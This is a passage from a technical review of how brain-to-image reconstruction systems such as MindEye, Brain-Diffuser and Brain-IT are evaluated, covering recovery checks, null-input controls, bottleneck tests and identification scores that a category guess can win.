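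A comparison on one person supports this. MindEye and MindEye2 were trained on the same 40 sessions, and MindEye scored 0.388 in pixel correlation while MindEye2 scored 0.376, even though MindEye2's generator is much better at returning a photograph from its embedding. MindEye's rough picture already supplied much of the layout, which may be why the new generator made so little difference.

Feng and colleagues warn that better scores may come from more powerful generators or closer alignment with pretrained embeddings rather than more faithful decoding. Researchers who introduce a new generator could address this by publishing recovery scores for the old and new generators. If recovery improves much more than reconstruction, the translator is the part that needs work. If both improve by similar amounts, the new generator may explain the better reconstructions.

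A recovery result limits what the features can convey through that generator, but it isn't a ceiling on every score a larger system can obtain. MindEye2's final pictures from scans average about 0.43 in SSIM, well above the 0.232 from true embeddings. The brain signal can't have given the generator more information about the photograph than the photograph's own embedding did. More likely, the full system's rough picture and refinement stage raised the score, since SSIM tends to favour smooth pictures over sharp ones with misplaced detail.

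### How much survives in VGG19

A common account of recognition networks is that each layer discards more of the picture, until only the object's identity is left. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this on VGG19 by taking a photograph's true features from one layer at a time and searching for a picture that reproduces them. For layer l, the search minimises

‖Φₗ(v) − Φₗ(I)‖² + α · TV(v)

where v is the picture under construction, Φₗ gives its features at layer l, and TV(v) is a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, with weight α.

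They ran the search in three ways:

- **Pixels only.** The search adjusts the pixels directly. It recovered the photographs reasonably well up to about layer 11 of 19.
- **A weak prior.** The search uses Deep Image Prior, the untrained network that also appears in Brain-IT's structural branch. Recovery extended to layer 13.
- **A learned prior.** The search adjusts the inputs of the natural-image network that Shen and colleagues used in 2019. Recovery extended to layer 15.

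The middle layers of a recognition network therefore keep far more of the picture than the common account suggests. One reason is that many units that respond to large, overlapping parts of the picture can jointly locate an edge, even though no single unit can.

The three layer numbers were judged by eye from three sample photographs. In a later review, Kamitani and colleagues show images recovered with a weak prior from layers as high as 15 and still describe them as perceptually similar to the originals. The order of the three methods is more reliable than the exact layer at which each one fails.

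### Why a stronger prior seems to recover more

All the searches use the same layer 15 features, but they recover the photograph only with the learned prior. The prior seems to have added information that the features lacked.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use a theorem called the data-processing inequality to explain why later processing can't add information about a target. For a recovery check, the inequality is

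I(original; features) ≥ I(original; output)

where I(a; b) is the amount that b reveals about a. It holds for any generator, however powerful, as long as nothing about the original reaches the output by another route. A generator can only preserve the information in the features or lose some of it.

So the learned prior must have either made better use of the information in layer 15 or filled in what photographs usually contain. Both are plausible. A search over raw pixels can settle on a noisy image whose features match the target's, and a prior that rules out such images helps recover the information in the features. The pixel search's failure at a high layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has lost the information.

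The other possibility is that the prior supplies information the features lack. For example, a picture might have two pixels and one feature that records only their sum. If the original is (3, 7), a search without a prior might return (5, 5), which matches the feature exactly. A search with a prior that has learned that the second pixel is always 4 brighter than the first would return (3, 7). But it would also return (3, 7) if the original were (8, 2), which has the same sum. The difference between the pixels comes from the prior, so the reconstruction is correct only when the original fits the pattern the prior has learned.

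In an extreme case, a generator that had memorised a million photographs would need only log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits to pick out any one of them. It would pass a recovery check on those photographs even if the features contained almost no information, but it would fail on every other picture.

A recovery check with a strong generator should therefore include pictures that the prior would guess wrongly, such as plain shapes, letters, or a kitchen with the sink on the ceiling. Pairs that differ in one unpredictable detail are better still. If two photographs of the same clock show different times and the generator returns the same time for both, the features or the generator has lost the position of the hands. Running a diffusion model several times with different starting noise also helps, because the features did not fix the details that change between runs. Researchers should not pick the best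 run by comparing it with the original, because that would add information about the original from outside the features.

Researchers have to use a system's own generator to find that system's ceiling, but a generator with a weak prior is better for finding out what the features contain, because it adds less of its own. The same applies when the features are an artificial network's embedding and no brain is involved.

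### What passing leaves open

Passing the recovery check shows only that the generator isn't what limits the reconstructions, which can still be spurious. For example, if the translator outputs the same typical embedding for every surfing photograph, an excellent generator will accurately draw that embedding rather than the photograph the person saw.

Perfect recovery is also easy to achieve by using raw pixels as the latent features and a generator that does nothing, but translating a scan into raw pixels is difficult. In Takagi and Nishimoto's original system, the translator predicted the caption features better than the compressed array, even though only the array is designed for recovering the picture. Good latent features have to do well at both recovery and translation, and Shirakawa and colleagues suggest looking for them in the intermediate layers of networks such as VGG19.

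### Reconstructing a picture or illustrating its meaning

If a system fails the recovery check but its pictures have the right content, they can still be useful as illustrations of decoded meaning. Shirakawa and colleagues give the example of the videos that accompanied a 2013 study in which Horikawa and colleagues decoded what people saw in their sleep.

An illustration of "a dog on a beach" is correct if the person saw a dog on a beach, whatever the breed. A reconstruction must also get the breed, the dog's position and the light on the water right, at least as far as the picture shows them. Illustrations suit questions about content. They let a reader quickly see what a translator extracted from thousands of voxels, and they might help someone who can't speak to convey that they want a glass of water, where it wouldn't matter that the generator invented the particular glass shown.

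Answering questions about appearance requires a reconstruction rather than an illustration. Kamitani and colleagues hope that clinicians will one day use decoded images to assess hallucinations. If a patient sees faces with distorted features, a generator that has learned what faces normally look like may draw an ordinary face. Such an illustration would correctly show that the patient saw a face but omit the distortion, which the clinician needed to know about.

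Features can preserve some aspects of a picture and lose others, so a generator may be able to return the original only in part. Kamitani and Shirakawa define the target of a reconstruction as a set of latent features instead of the image, and require researchers to fix those features independently of the translator and the generator. By that standard, a text-guided system can succeed at decoding meaning without reproducing the photograph. Its developers could show this by printing the nearest caption beside the picture, or by showing several pictures generated from the same features. If those pictures show different dogs on different beaches, readers will not mistake any one of them for the dog in the photograph.

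## Remove the brain signal and see what remains

A recovery check gives the generator perfect features. The opposite test runs the whole system on a null input, such as random noise or a brain scan from a different picture, and compares the result with the real scan's reconstruction. Any quality that remains must come from the generative prior, what the translator learned about typical training pictures, or lenient scoring, rather than from the person's response to the picture.

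The test requires a second run with different input, but no new scans and usually no new training. Some null inputs remove much more than others, so the result depends on which one the researchers choose.

### Four kinds of null input

The crudest null input is Gaussian noise, which gives every voxel a random number from a bell-shaped distribution. Noise lacks the structure of a real scan, in which neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. The translator was not trained on anything like it, so the output may get worse partly because the input is unfamiliar.

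A second method shuffles real voxel values across trials. If the test scans are arranged in a table with one row per picture and one column per voxel, the method shuffles each column separately. Each voxel keeps its usual range of values, but a row now mixes responses to different pictures, such as one voxel's response to a giraffe and another's to a kitchen.

Shuffling has the side effect of making a linear translator's predictions vary less. Suppose a translator predicts a feature by averaging 100 voxels that rise and fall together. In real scans, this average varies as much as a single voxel does. After shuffling, most of the ups and downs cancel out, and the average varies a tenth as much. The predicted feature therefore stays close to its average over the training pictures, and the generator draws something typical of the training set.

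A third option is to pair a real scan with the wrong picture. The system receives the scan of the giraffe, and the researchers score its output against the surfer. The scan is natural, but in NSD a scan picked at random will sometimes come from another surfing photograph, about one time in 40 if the dataset's roughly 40 clusters are equally common.

With films, the wrong scan must also come from a moment far enough from the right one. *NEURONS++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of films cut into one-second clips. With a random split into training and test clips, the response to a test clip correlated at 0.43, on average, with the response to the adjacent training clip, because the blood response lasts several seconds. A neighbouring clip's scan would be a poor null input, since it still contains some of the right signal.

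The strictest option is to swap scans within a category, for example by replacing the brain scan recorded for one surfing photograph with the scan recorded for another. A system that gets only "surfing" from the scan will do equally well with either one. If the output gets worse, the system must have been using something that distinguishes one surfing photograph from another.

| Null input | What it keeps | What a drop in quality shows |
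|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Nothing from the scans | The output depends on the input in some way |
| Voxel values shuffled across trials | Each voxel's range of values | The output depends on how voxels vary together |
| Scan of a different picture | Everything about a real scan except its link to the picture | The output depends on what the person saw, at least on its category |
| Scan of a different picture from the same category | The same, plus the category | The output depends on something that varies within the category |

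Even a category such as surfing can include both close-ups and distant figures on large waves, so a drop could mean only that the system can tell these two types of photograph apart. Researchers could make the test harder by swapping each scan with that of the most similar test picture, chosen with a measure such as DreamSim. Plotting the drop against that similarity would show how fine a difference the system can detect.

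### Shuffled scans and the best of five

Shirakawa and colleagues used voxel shuffling to test Takagi and Nishimoto's original system. In one version they shuffled only the data used to predict the rough picture and kept the real scans for the caption features. In another they shuffled the data for both. Each time they generated five pictures and kept the one most similar to the test photograph, as measured with several recognition networks. Both versions produced convincing pictures, although the second used no information from the scans about what the person had seen.

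The selection rule came from Takagi and Nishimoto, who used it to choose the pictures in their original paper but switched to a random choice in their follow-up report. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not use it for Brain-Diffuser's pictures.

Selection makes a large difference. If a picture made from null input has probability p of looking convincing, the chance that at least one of n independent pictures does is

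1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and n = 5, the chance of at least one convincing match is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. Even with p = 0.02, about 10% of the test photographs will have a convincing match among their five pictures. In a test set of 982 photographs, that is about 94, more than enough to supply the handful of examples needed for a figure in a paper.

These numbers assume that the five pictures are independent, but they share the same predicted features and differ only in their starting noise. If the features describe a giraffe, all five attempts to reconstruct the surfer will probably fail. The gain from selection is therefore smaller than the formula gives, and it would vanish if all five always succeeded or failed together.

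Selecting a picture by comparing it with the test photograph also adds information that was not in the scan. Choosing one of five pictures can add up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, almost half of the 5.3 bits needed to pick one of 40 types of scene.

Shirakawa and colleagues think output dimension collapse explains the result. If the translator can produce only a limited range of familiar content, a few attempts will often include something like the test photograph. This is plausible, but selecting among a good generator's outputs would produce some convincing matches even without collapse. Their evidence is also a set of example pictures, and they don't report how often shuffled and real scans produced a convincing picture under the same selection rule. Those two rates would determine how much a convincing picture should count as evidence (its likelihood ratio).

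The experiment shows that hand-picked pictures from this system are weak evidence of decoding. The system does use the scan, though, because it scores 77.0% in pairwise identification and would score about 50% if it ignored the scan.

*Seeing Without Seeing* proposes a reporting checklist under which researchers fix the number of pictures per scan and the selection rule before evaluation, draw their displayed examples at random, and report how much the results vary with the starting noise. Selection that uses only the scan, as in MindEye, is still fair, but the null runs should then use the same selection rule, because choosing among many candidates can also make pictures from null input look better.

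### Squeezing the scan through a bottleneck

A null input removes all the useful signal at once. Mayo and colleagues instead reduce the signal step by step, with a method they call BrainBits. For Brain-Diffuser, they insert a bottleneck between the scan and the predicted features:

h = Ax

Here x is the scan, with about 14,000 voxel values, and h is a much shorter list of L numbers. Each number in h is a weighted sum of the voxel values, with the weights in A. A second mapping predicts all the VDVAE and CLIP features from h. A detail of the photograph that affects the scan but not h cannot affect the reconstructed image.

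Mayo and colleagues trained the two mappings together to minimise the error in the predicted features, so the training searches for the L combinations of voxels that best predict those features. They weighted the caption features twice as heavily as the VDVAE features, and the CLIP image features four times as heavily as the VDVAE features. They repeated the training with different values of L and scored the resulting pictures.

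To see what the system produces from its priors alone, they also trained a baseline with no brain signal, replacing the scans with Gaussian noise and training the bottleneck again. This differs from feeding noise into a finished system, because a translator trained on noise can learn to ignore its input and predict something close to the average features every time.

With L = 50, Brain-Diffuser kept most of its performance:

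| Measure | Score from noise | Performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim similarity | about 0.15 | 75% |
| CLIP embedding similarity | about 0.48 | 95% |
| SSIM | about 0.15 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | about 0.05 | 89% |

The 2023 version of Takagi and Nishimoto's system showed a similar trend. It predicts the rough picture and the caption from separate sets of brain areas, so Mayo and colleagues gave it two bottlenecks of equal size.

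The scores from noise vary a lot between measures. Without any brain signal, Brain-Diffuser still reaches a respectable-sounding CLIP similarity of 0.48, but its pixel correlation is only about 0.05, compared with 0.305 for the first participant's real scans. The layout that many COCO photographs share therefore adds little to pixel correlation when the system doesn't know what kind of scene to draw. It could add more once the system has decoded "surfing" from the scan, and measuring that would require swapping scans within the surfing category.

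### Do the percentages subtract the baseline?

"Performance kept" could mean the score with a bottleneck divided by the score without one. It could also mean the same ratio after subtracting the score obtained with noise, so that only the improvement over the prior counts. Mayo and colleagues don't say which they used.

The difference could be substantial. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP similarity with perfect features is only about 0.88, so if the percentages are simple ratios, pictures made from noise would "keep" at least 0.48/0.88, or 55%, of the original performance. Suppose the full system scores 0.70 and the version with the bottleneck scores 95% of that, or 0.665. After subtracting the baseline, the share kept is

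(0.665 − 0.48) / (0.70 − 0.48) ≈ 84%

Another experiment in the same study suggests that Mayo and colleagues had already subtracted the baseline. They also tested a system that turns fMRI into text, and report that a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers recovered 50% of its performance on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A perfect match scores 1, and text generated from noise scored about 0.79. If 50% were a simple ratio, text generated from real scans through the bottleneck would have scored no more than 0.5, far below the text from noise. So they almost certainly subtracted the baseline when calculating the text percentages. They probably did the same for the pictures, in which case 50 numbers preserve most of what the scan adds to the standard scores.

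### How much sixteen dimensions can hold

The 50 numbers are also partly redundant. Mayo and colleagues found that an average of about 16 independent directions (principal components) per participant were enough to account for 95% of the variation in h, compared with 2,257 for the original scans. They conclude that Brain-Diffuser uses relatively little of the neural recording and that much of the detail in its pictures comes from the generator's prior.

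Comparing 16 with 2,257 exaggerates how much signal is lost. Noise in the scanner and in the brain adds variation in nearly every direction, so much of the 2,257 may have nothing to do with the photograph, and a good translator should discard that part. A fairer comparison would count only the directions in which the brain responds the same way each time the person sees the same picture.

A 16-dimensional bottleneck can also, in principle, carry enough information to identify each of NSD's 982 test photographs. If each dimension can reliably take one of four levels, it carries 2 bits, so all 16 carry 32 bits. Telling the photographs apart takes only about 10 bits.

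How many bits each dimension really carries depends on noise. For a number with normally distributed signal and noise, the limit is

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

For each dimension to carry 2 bits, its signal variance must be 15 times its noise variance, which is optimistic for fMRI. If the two variances are equal, each dimension carries half a bit and all 16 carry 8 bits. That would be too little to identify one of 982 photographs reliably, but more than enough to identify the type of scene. The study gives no estimate of the noise in h, so its results are compatible with either case.

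Miyawaki and colleagues' early system shows the problem with judging a system by the size of its bottleneck. It would perform just as well with a bottleneck of 100 numbers, one per patch, yet it could reconstruct letters without having been trained on any. Mayo and colleagues would like systems to need a large bottleneck to reach full performance. By that standard, a system that used a compact, accurate description of the scan would look worse than one that needed thousands of numbers to produce the same pictures.

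BrainBits doesn't show why performance levels off at around 50 numbers. The scans may contain little more usable information, or the translator may be unable to extract more, as output dimension collapse would predict. It's also possible that the generator doesn't use the additional information, or that the scores don't reflect it.

Capacity is also only an upper limit on how much information the bottleneck carries about the photograph. Swapping the 50 numbers between two test photographs of the same category would directly test what they contain. If each reconstruction still matched its original photograph just as well after the swap, the numbers would carry little information beyond the category.

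### Which parts of the brain the bottleneck uses

Mayo and colleagues also mapped the weights in A back onto the brain. Most of the weight fell on the parts of early visual cortex that respond to the edges of the field of view. Larger bottlenecks put more weight on these same parts instead of adding new ones.

This suggests that the translator extracts more than a category. Early visual areas respond to edges and contrast at particular places in the visual field, whereas object categories are easier to decode from areas further forward in the brain. A translator that extracted only categories would probably rely on those forward areas.

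They then tried to decode four properties of the photograph from bottlenecks of different sizes. They could decode brightness, contrast and edge strength from small bottlenecks, and accuracy soon stopped improving as the bottlenecks grew. Decoding the class of the largest object, out of 61 classes, required a larger bottleneck. If Brain-Diffuser's translator only sorted scans into categories, object class should have been among the first properties they could decode.

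Neither result rules out a weaker version of the critique, in which the system combines a category with a rough layout. Low-level properties can help to identify a category, since surfing photographs tend to be bright and blue with few strong edges in the background. The same bottleneck was also used for both the rough picture and the CLIP embeddings, and the caption features rely less on early visual areas than the rough picture does. A separate bottleneck for the caption features would better test the claim about categories.

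Large weights are also an unreliable sign of where information comes from. Suppose voxel A contains signal plus noise and voxel B contains only the same noise. The best estimate of the signal is A − B, which gives both voxels equally large weights, although B contains no signal. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing a region and measuring how much the output gets worse.

### Comparing bottlenecks between systems

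In *MoRE-Brain*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the bottleneck test to three newer systems, including their own. The other two were MindEye2 and MindBridge, which also shares a model between people. MoRE-Brain sorts voxels into groups and processes each group with a small specialised network called an expert. It has four levels, with two experts at the first and 16 at the last, and the experts' outputs guide an adapted version of Stable Diffusion XL.

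MoRE-Brain's scores fell consistently on most measures as the bottleneck narrowed, while those of MindEye2 and MindBridge fell less. Wei and colleagues conclude that MoRE-Brain relies more on the scan and the other two more on learned priors.

That is one possible reason for a steeper fall. Another is that MoRE-Brain's design works less well with compressed input, since it was built to send different voxels to different experts. The steepness of the curve mainly measures how far a system's brain signal can be compressed. Comparing a system's full score with its score on a null input would measure how much it depends on that signal.

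Wei and colleagues also ran each system on random scans. Even then, the cosine similarity between MindEye2's predicted CLIP embeddings and the true ones was about 0.8, and it stayed high at every bottleneck size. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.) The researchers suggest that MindEye2 has learned such a strong bias towards plausible content that it outweighs the scan.

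A high similarity on random input may have a simpler cause. Embeddings of different photographs can share a large common part. Suppose that each embedding consists of a shared part of length 2 and an individual part of length 1, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between any two photographs is then

2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

A translator that always output the embedding of some unrelated photograph would score 0.8, and one that output only the shared part would score about 0.89. If MindEye2's embeddings are similar, its score mostly reflects that its output is a typical CLIP embedding. Subtracting the average embedding before comparing would remove the shared part and show what the scan contributes.

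Other evidence shows that MindEye2 does not ignore the scan. In Beliy and colleagues' test with 1,000 photographs, MindEye2 succeeded 23.8% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Wei and colleagues also found that it scored relatively low on the other measures when the input was random. The result of about 0.8 is therefore a better argument against using raw cosine similarity than against MindEye2.

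### Removing and boosting brain regions

Another approach is to alter the scan and check whether the output changes as expected. Wang and colleagues ran three such tests on Neurons++, a system that reconstructs photographs and film clips, using scans of people watching films.

In the first test, they took the scans of two clips, xᵢ and xⱼ, and fed the system

xⱼ + α(xⱼ − xᵢ)

With α = −0.5, the input lies halfway between the two scans, and positive values move it further from xᵢ. The pictures changed smoothly in the expected direction. Wang and colleagues present this as a qualitative check, partly because they rescale each altered scan before decoding it, so equal steps in α don't change the input by exactly equal amounts. A generator can also blend smoothly between "face" and "building", so a system that decodes only categories might pass this test too.

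In the second test, Wang and colleagues set all the voxels in each of eight brain regions to zero, one region at a time, and measured how far the predicted CLIP embedding moved for each clip. They then checked whether removing the regions that had responded most to that clip moved the embedding most. For the main participant, the rank correlation between a region's activity and the effect of removing it averaged 0.63 when both came from the same clip and 0.27 when they came from different clips. A similar gap appeared in five more people, three of them from a second dataset.

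Wang and colleagues conclude that the translator uses regions relevant to what the person saw. To check whether region size explained the result, they randomly divided the same voxels into eight groups of matching sizes, 1,000 times. The gap was 0.36 with the real regions and averaged 0.06 with the random groups, and no random division produced a gap close to 0.36.

However, an untrained translator might show a similar pattern. Replacing a very active region's values with zeros changes the input a lot, which usually changes the output a lot. The random groups don't control for this, because each one mixes voxels from all over the visual cortex, so the groups have similar average activity. Repeating the test on the same network with random weights would show how much of the gap comes from training. Measuring whether removing a region makes the embedding less accurate would also help, since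 the present test only measures how much the embedding changes.

Wang and colleagues measured the embedding rather than the final picture to keep the generator's randomness out of the result. Their test therefore doesn't show how much of the change would appear in the picture.

In the third test, they boosted a region instead of removing it. They set every voxel in a face or place region to a high value, reduced all other voxels to a tenth of their values, and generated pictures. A CLIP-based classifier then scored how much each picture looked like a face or a place. In the main participant, boosting the face region raised the average face score from 0.665 to 0.997, and boosting the place region raised the place score from 0.258 to 0.401. Each boost lowered the score for the other category.

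The three people in the second dataset showed the same pattern, but two further participants from the first dataset did not. Boosting the face region lowered the face score by 0.237 in one of them, and boosting the place region lowered the place score by 0.207 in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest caution because the altered scans are unlike natural brain activity, and they propose a milder boost that leaves the other voxels unchanged.

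Like Ozcelik and VanRullen's experiment with artificial scans, the boosting test suggests that the translator has learned what these regions do. But a classifier attached to an image generator would also produce more faces when the face region is active. Testing for finer detail would need a more specific change, such as altering the voxels that respond to the upper left of the visual field and checking whether only that part of the picture changes.

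### A score for neural dependence

*Seeing Without Seeing* proposes combining the null controls into a single score called neural dependence. In its normalised form, it is

neural dependence = (S_real − S_null) / (S_real − S_chance)

S_real is the average score with real scans, S_null is the average score with null input, and S_chance is the score expected from guessing. A value of 0 means the null input did as well as the real scans, and a value of 1 means the null input did no better than guessing. Real and null runs use the same trained system and the same starting noise, so only the input differs.

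The main null inputs are scans of any other picture and scans of another picture from the same category. Researchers would report neural dependence for both. A system that decodes only the category should score well above 0 with the first and about 0 with the second. The score can exceed 1 if the null input does worse than chance, or fall below 0 if it does better than the real scan. The review recommends reporting such values unchanged, since they can reveal a problem with the measure.

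The idea is useful, but nobody has validated the score on independent data. The review presents it as a diagnostic whose sensitivity and specificity are still unknown. One way to validate it would be to mix real scans with increasing amounts of noise and check whether the score falls steadily as the signal disappears.

Its value also depends heavily on the measure used. CLIP similarity has no obvious chance level. Suppose again that real scans score 0.70, against Brain-Diffuser's baseline of 0.48. If chance means a similarity of 0, neural dependence is 0.22/0.70, or about 0.31. If chance means the similarity of pictures the system generates from noise, neural dependence is 0.22/0.22, or 1. The same results could therefore support a claim that about a third of the score depends on the brain, or that all of it does.

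Pairwise identification has a clear chance level of 50%, but it causes a different problem. With scans of other pictures chosen at random, the null score is also about 50%, so neural dependence is about 1 for any system that beats chance. Swapping within a category avoids this, but it can make even a perfect system look poor. Suppose the test set has ten equally common categories, and the system returns an exact copy of whatever the person saw. With real scans it scores 100%. Given the scan of another surfing photograph, it returns a copy of that photograph. This copy will usually be closer to the target than a comparison picture from the other nine categories is, and it will win about half the time against a comparison picture of surfing. The null score is therefore about 95%, and neural dependence is only

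(100 − 95) / (100 − 50) = 0.1

The value is low because nine out of ten comparisons require only the category. Drawing every comparison picture from the target's own category fixes this. The perfect system then scores 100% with the right scan and about 50% with the wrong one, so its neural dependence is 1. A system that decodes only categories scores about 50% with either scan, which makes the denominator close to zero and the ratio meaningless. Researchers should therefore always report the two original scores alongside the ratio.

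Null controls are not yet routine. Of the ten mental imagery studies the review checked, one reported a suitable null control in a fully checkable form and five did so in part. The study with the full control decodes which object a person is imagining and doesn't reconstruct pictures. Two of the studies with partial controls use a version that works well with human raters. The raters see a target and two reconstructions from the same system, one made from the right scan and one from a different scan, and choose the closer match. Both reconstructions look equally finished, so realism gives neither an advantage. Taking the second scan from the same category as the target would make this the stricter test.

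## Choose scores that a category guess cannot win

Researchers use the same few scores to compare real scans with null inputs, wide bottlenecks with narrow ones, and new systems with old ones. If a system can get near-perfect scores by recovering only "surfing" from the scan and drawing any surfer, these comparisons can't distinguish it from a system that recovers the particular surfer the participant saw.

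### The usual eight scores

Most studies that test on NSD report the eight scores below. Six of these scores compare features that pretrained image networks extract from the reconstruction and the original.

| Score | What it compares | What can raise it without the right details |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | Pixel values, position by position | Large light and dark areas in the right places |
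| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | Blur |
| AlexNet, layer 2 | Pairwise identification by edges and textures | Similar textures or a similar background |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | Pairwise identification by larger patterns | Shapes typical of the category |
| Inception | Pairwise identification by object features | The right kind of object |
| CLIP | Pairwise identification by content | The right kind of scene |
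| EfficientNet distance | Average difference in object features (lower is better) | The right kind of object |
| SwAV distance | The same, with a network trained without labels | A typical picture of the right kind |

Ranking reconstructions by SSIM often gives a different order from ranking them by the other scores. Brain-Diffuser beat MindEye on SSIM, 0.356 to 0.323, but lost on the other seven scores. MindEye's rough pictures, which Scotti and colleagues describe as blurry and lacking high-level content, scored 0.479 on SSIM, well above its finished ones.

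The network-based scores have a different weakness, which is that another photograph of a similar scene can win more than 80% of pairwise comparisons. This happened with a version of MindEye that has no generator. For each scan, it searches LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web pictures, and outputs an existing photograph that matches the decoded CLIP embedding. These photographs won between 84.0% and 92.6% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the network, and beat Takagi and Nishimoto's diffusion pictures on all four pairwise scores. Few can have been the photograph the person saw, because their average pixel correlation with the originals was only 0.130.

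The two distance scores have no obvious chance level, so a value such as MindEye's 0.645 on EfficientNet is hard to interpret on its own. They are mainly useful for ranking one system against another.

### What the category is worth

Suppose a test set has k equally common categories, and a system recovers the category of each picture but nothing that distinguishes pictures within it. In a pairwise test, the comparison picture belongs to the same category as the target with probability 1/k. The system then has to guess, and wins half the time. Otherwise the comparison picture comes from another category, and the system wins with some probability q. Shirakawa and colleagues combine the two cases:

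Acc = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

If the system always wins when the categories differ (q = 1), its expected score is 75% with two categories and 98.75% with 40, roughly the number of clusters in NSD.

A system that returned perfect copies would score 100%. With 40 categories, getting the category right raises the score 48.75 points above chance, and reproducing everything that distinguishes one surfing photograph from another adds only the last 1.25 points.

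A category-only system could match the published results without always picking the right category. It could reach MindEye's 94.1% on the CLIP comparison by picking the right cluster for about 91% of the photographs and a random wrong one for the rest. To reach Brain-IT's 96.4%, it would need to pick the right cluster about 95% of the time. MindEye and Brain-IT may recover much more than the cluster, but these scores can't show whether they do.

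The calculation is approximate because real clusters differ in size and overlap. If some are much larger than others, two random pictures are more likely to share a cluster, and the category-only score falls. But a system that mistakes skiing for snowboarding will still win most comparisons. Shirakawa and colleagues warn that recovering little more than overall brightness can also produce a high identification score.

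Adding candidates makes the test much harder to win by category. With N candidates drawn at random, a category-only system narrows the choice to those in the right category and then guesses. If M of the other candidates share the target's category, it succeeds with probability 1/(1 + M). Averaging over random draws gives

Acc = (k/N) × [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᴺ]

For 40 categories, the results are:

| Candidates | Pure guessing | Category only |
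|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98.75% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 982 | 0.1% | 4% |

### MindEye and the zebras

The best evidence that diffusion systems recover more than categories comes from a retrieval test. Scotti and colleagues computed MindEye's embedding for each test scan from their first participant, then picked the photograph with the most similar CLIP embedding from the 982 in the NSD test set. They picked the right one 93.2% of the time. The set includes more than a dozen zebras, so a system that recovered only "zebra" would have picked the right zebra photograph less than one time in twelve.

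A system that knew only which of 40 clusters a photograph belonged to would pick the right photograph about 4% of the time. To reach 93.2%, it would need categories so narrow that almost every photograph had its own. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that an embedding with this success rate must carry at least 8.9 of the 9.9 bits needed to identify one of 982 equally likely photographs, compared with 5.3 bits for the cluster.

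The result also holds beyond one person. Across four people, MindEye picked the right photograph for a scan from 300 candidates 93.6% of the time on average. In the reverse task, picking the right scan for a photograph, the average was 90.1%. Each scan was an average over three showings of the photograph.

This shows that the scans, and the embedding MindEye decodes from them, contain a lot of information about individual photographs, but not which details they contain. One zebra photograph may be a close-up and another a distant herd, and the embedding could separate them without recording anything about the stripes. The details probably include some layout, because accuracy in the 300-candidate test fell from 89.6% to 61.1% when the researchers predicted only the single CLIP vector for the whole picture, without the patch vectors. That version also had about a seventh as many parameters,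 so the missing patch vectors may not explain the whole drop.

The retrieval test also distinguishes systems with similar pairwise scores. Brain-Diffuser scores 91.5% on the CLIP comparison, less than three points behind MindEye. But with 300 candidates, its embedding retrieved the right photograph only 21.1% of the time, not far above the 13% expected from knowing the cluster.

But a low retrieval score doesn't prove that the information is missing. When Scotti and colleagues trained MindEye with a loss that works in only one direction, the same embeddings gave the right scan for a photograph 78.4% of the time but the right photograph for a scan only 23.7% of the time. Some photographs can be the closest match for many scans, which makes it hard to find the right photograph for a scan even though the embeddings contain plenty of information. Brain-Diffuser's training did nothing to prevent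 this, so its 21.1% may understate what its embedding contains.

### From the embedding to the picture

MindEye's retrieval result comes from a different embedding than the one used to generate its pictures. After the shared part of the network, MindEye splits into two branches. A contrastively trained projector produces the embedding for retrieval, and the diffusion prior produces the embedding that goes to the generator.

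Scotti and colleagues tested what happens when they change these parts, and found that retrieval and picture quality can move in opposite directions:

| Version | Right photograph out of 300 | Pictures, CLIP comparison | Pictures, pixel correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network only | 13.3% | 82.6% | 0.119 |
| With projector | 88.8% | 77.3% | 0.154 |
| With diffusion prior, no projector | 93.4% | 95.1% | 0.206 |
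| With both | 97.2% | 95.0% | 0.198 |

Adding the projector raised retrieval accuracy from 13.3% to 88.8% but lowered the pictures' scores on the CLIP comparison. A system can therefore have an embedding that usually identifies the right photograph and still produce a picture that doesn't reflect that accuracy.

Some of the detail in the retrieval embedding reaches MindEye's final pictures, because the system generates 16 pictures per scan and uses that embedding to choose among them. This choice can add at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. The generator limits what else can reach the final pictures, since Versatile Diffusion loses much of the layout even when given the photograph's true CLIP embedding.

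A fairer test of the pictures is to run the search with the finished reconstructions instead of the decoded embeddings. Beliy and colleagues ran a test close to this one, with 1,000 candidates. MindEye2's pictures passed 23.8% of the time and Brain-IT's 39.3%. A system that recovered only the cluster would pass about 4% of the time, and it would have to distinguish about 240 equally common categories to match MindEye2. So these pictures carry information that distinguishes photographs of the same kind, though far less than MindEye's embedding does. However, the test compared CLIP embeddings, and both systems train on CLIP features, so part of their success may come from details that affect CLIP embeddings but that a viewer wouldn't notice.

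### A disputed result on imagined pictures

This problem is more serious when researchers score a picture in the same feature space that the system used to make it. This is called circular scoring, and it is central to a dispute over a study of mental imagery.

In *Mental image reconstruction from human brain activity* (2024), Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima tried to reconstruct natural pictures that people had only imagined. They used scans that Shen and colleagues had published in 2019 and extended iCNN, the feature-matching search from the same paper. They added a CLIP image embedding to the features being matched. They also added random noise to the later steps of the search. This technique, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is meant to sample from the range of plausible pictures instead of settling on one.

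They reported that the new method identified imagined pictures 75.6% of the time in a pairwise test, compared with 50.4% for the older method. For pictures that people saw, the figures were 90.7% and 64.3%. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Mental image reconstruction using generative AI* announced the result as a world first.

*Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reran the method with the code and decoded features that Koide-Majima and colleagues had released. The reanalysis comes from the Kyoto and ATR group that developed iCNN, which has a stake in the comparison. The sides also overlap, because Kei Majima, who wrote the disputed study with two colleagues, co-wrote the 2019 iCNN paper and the 2024 critique of diffusion systems.

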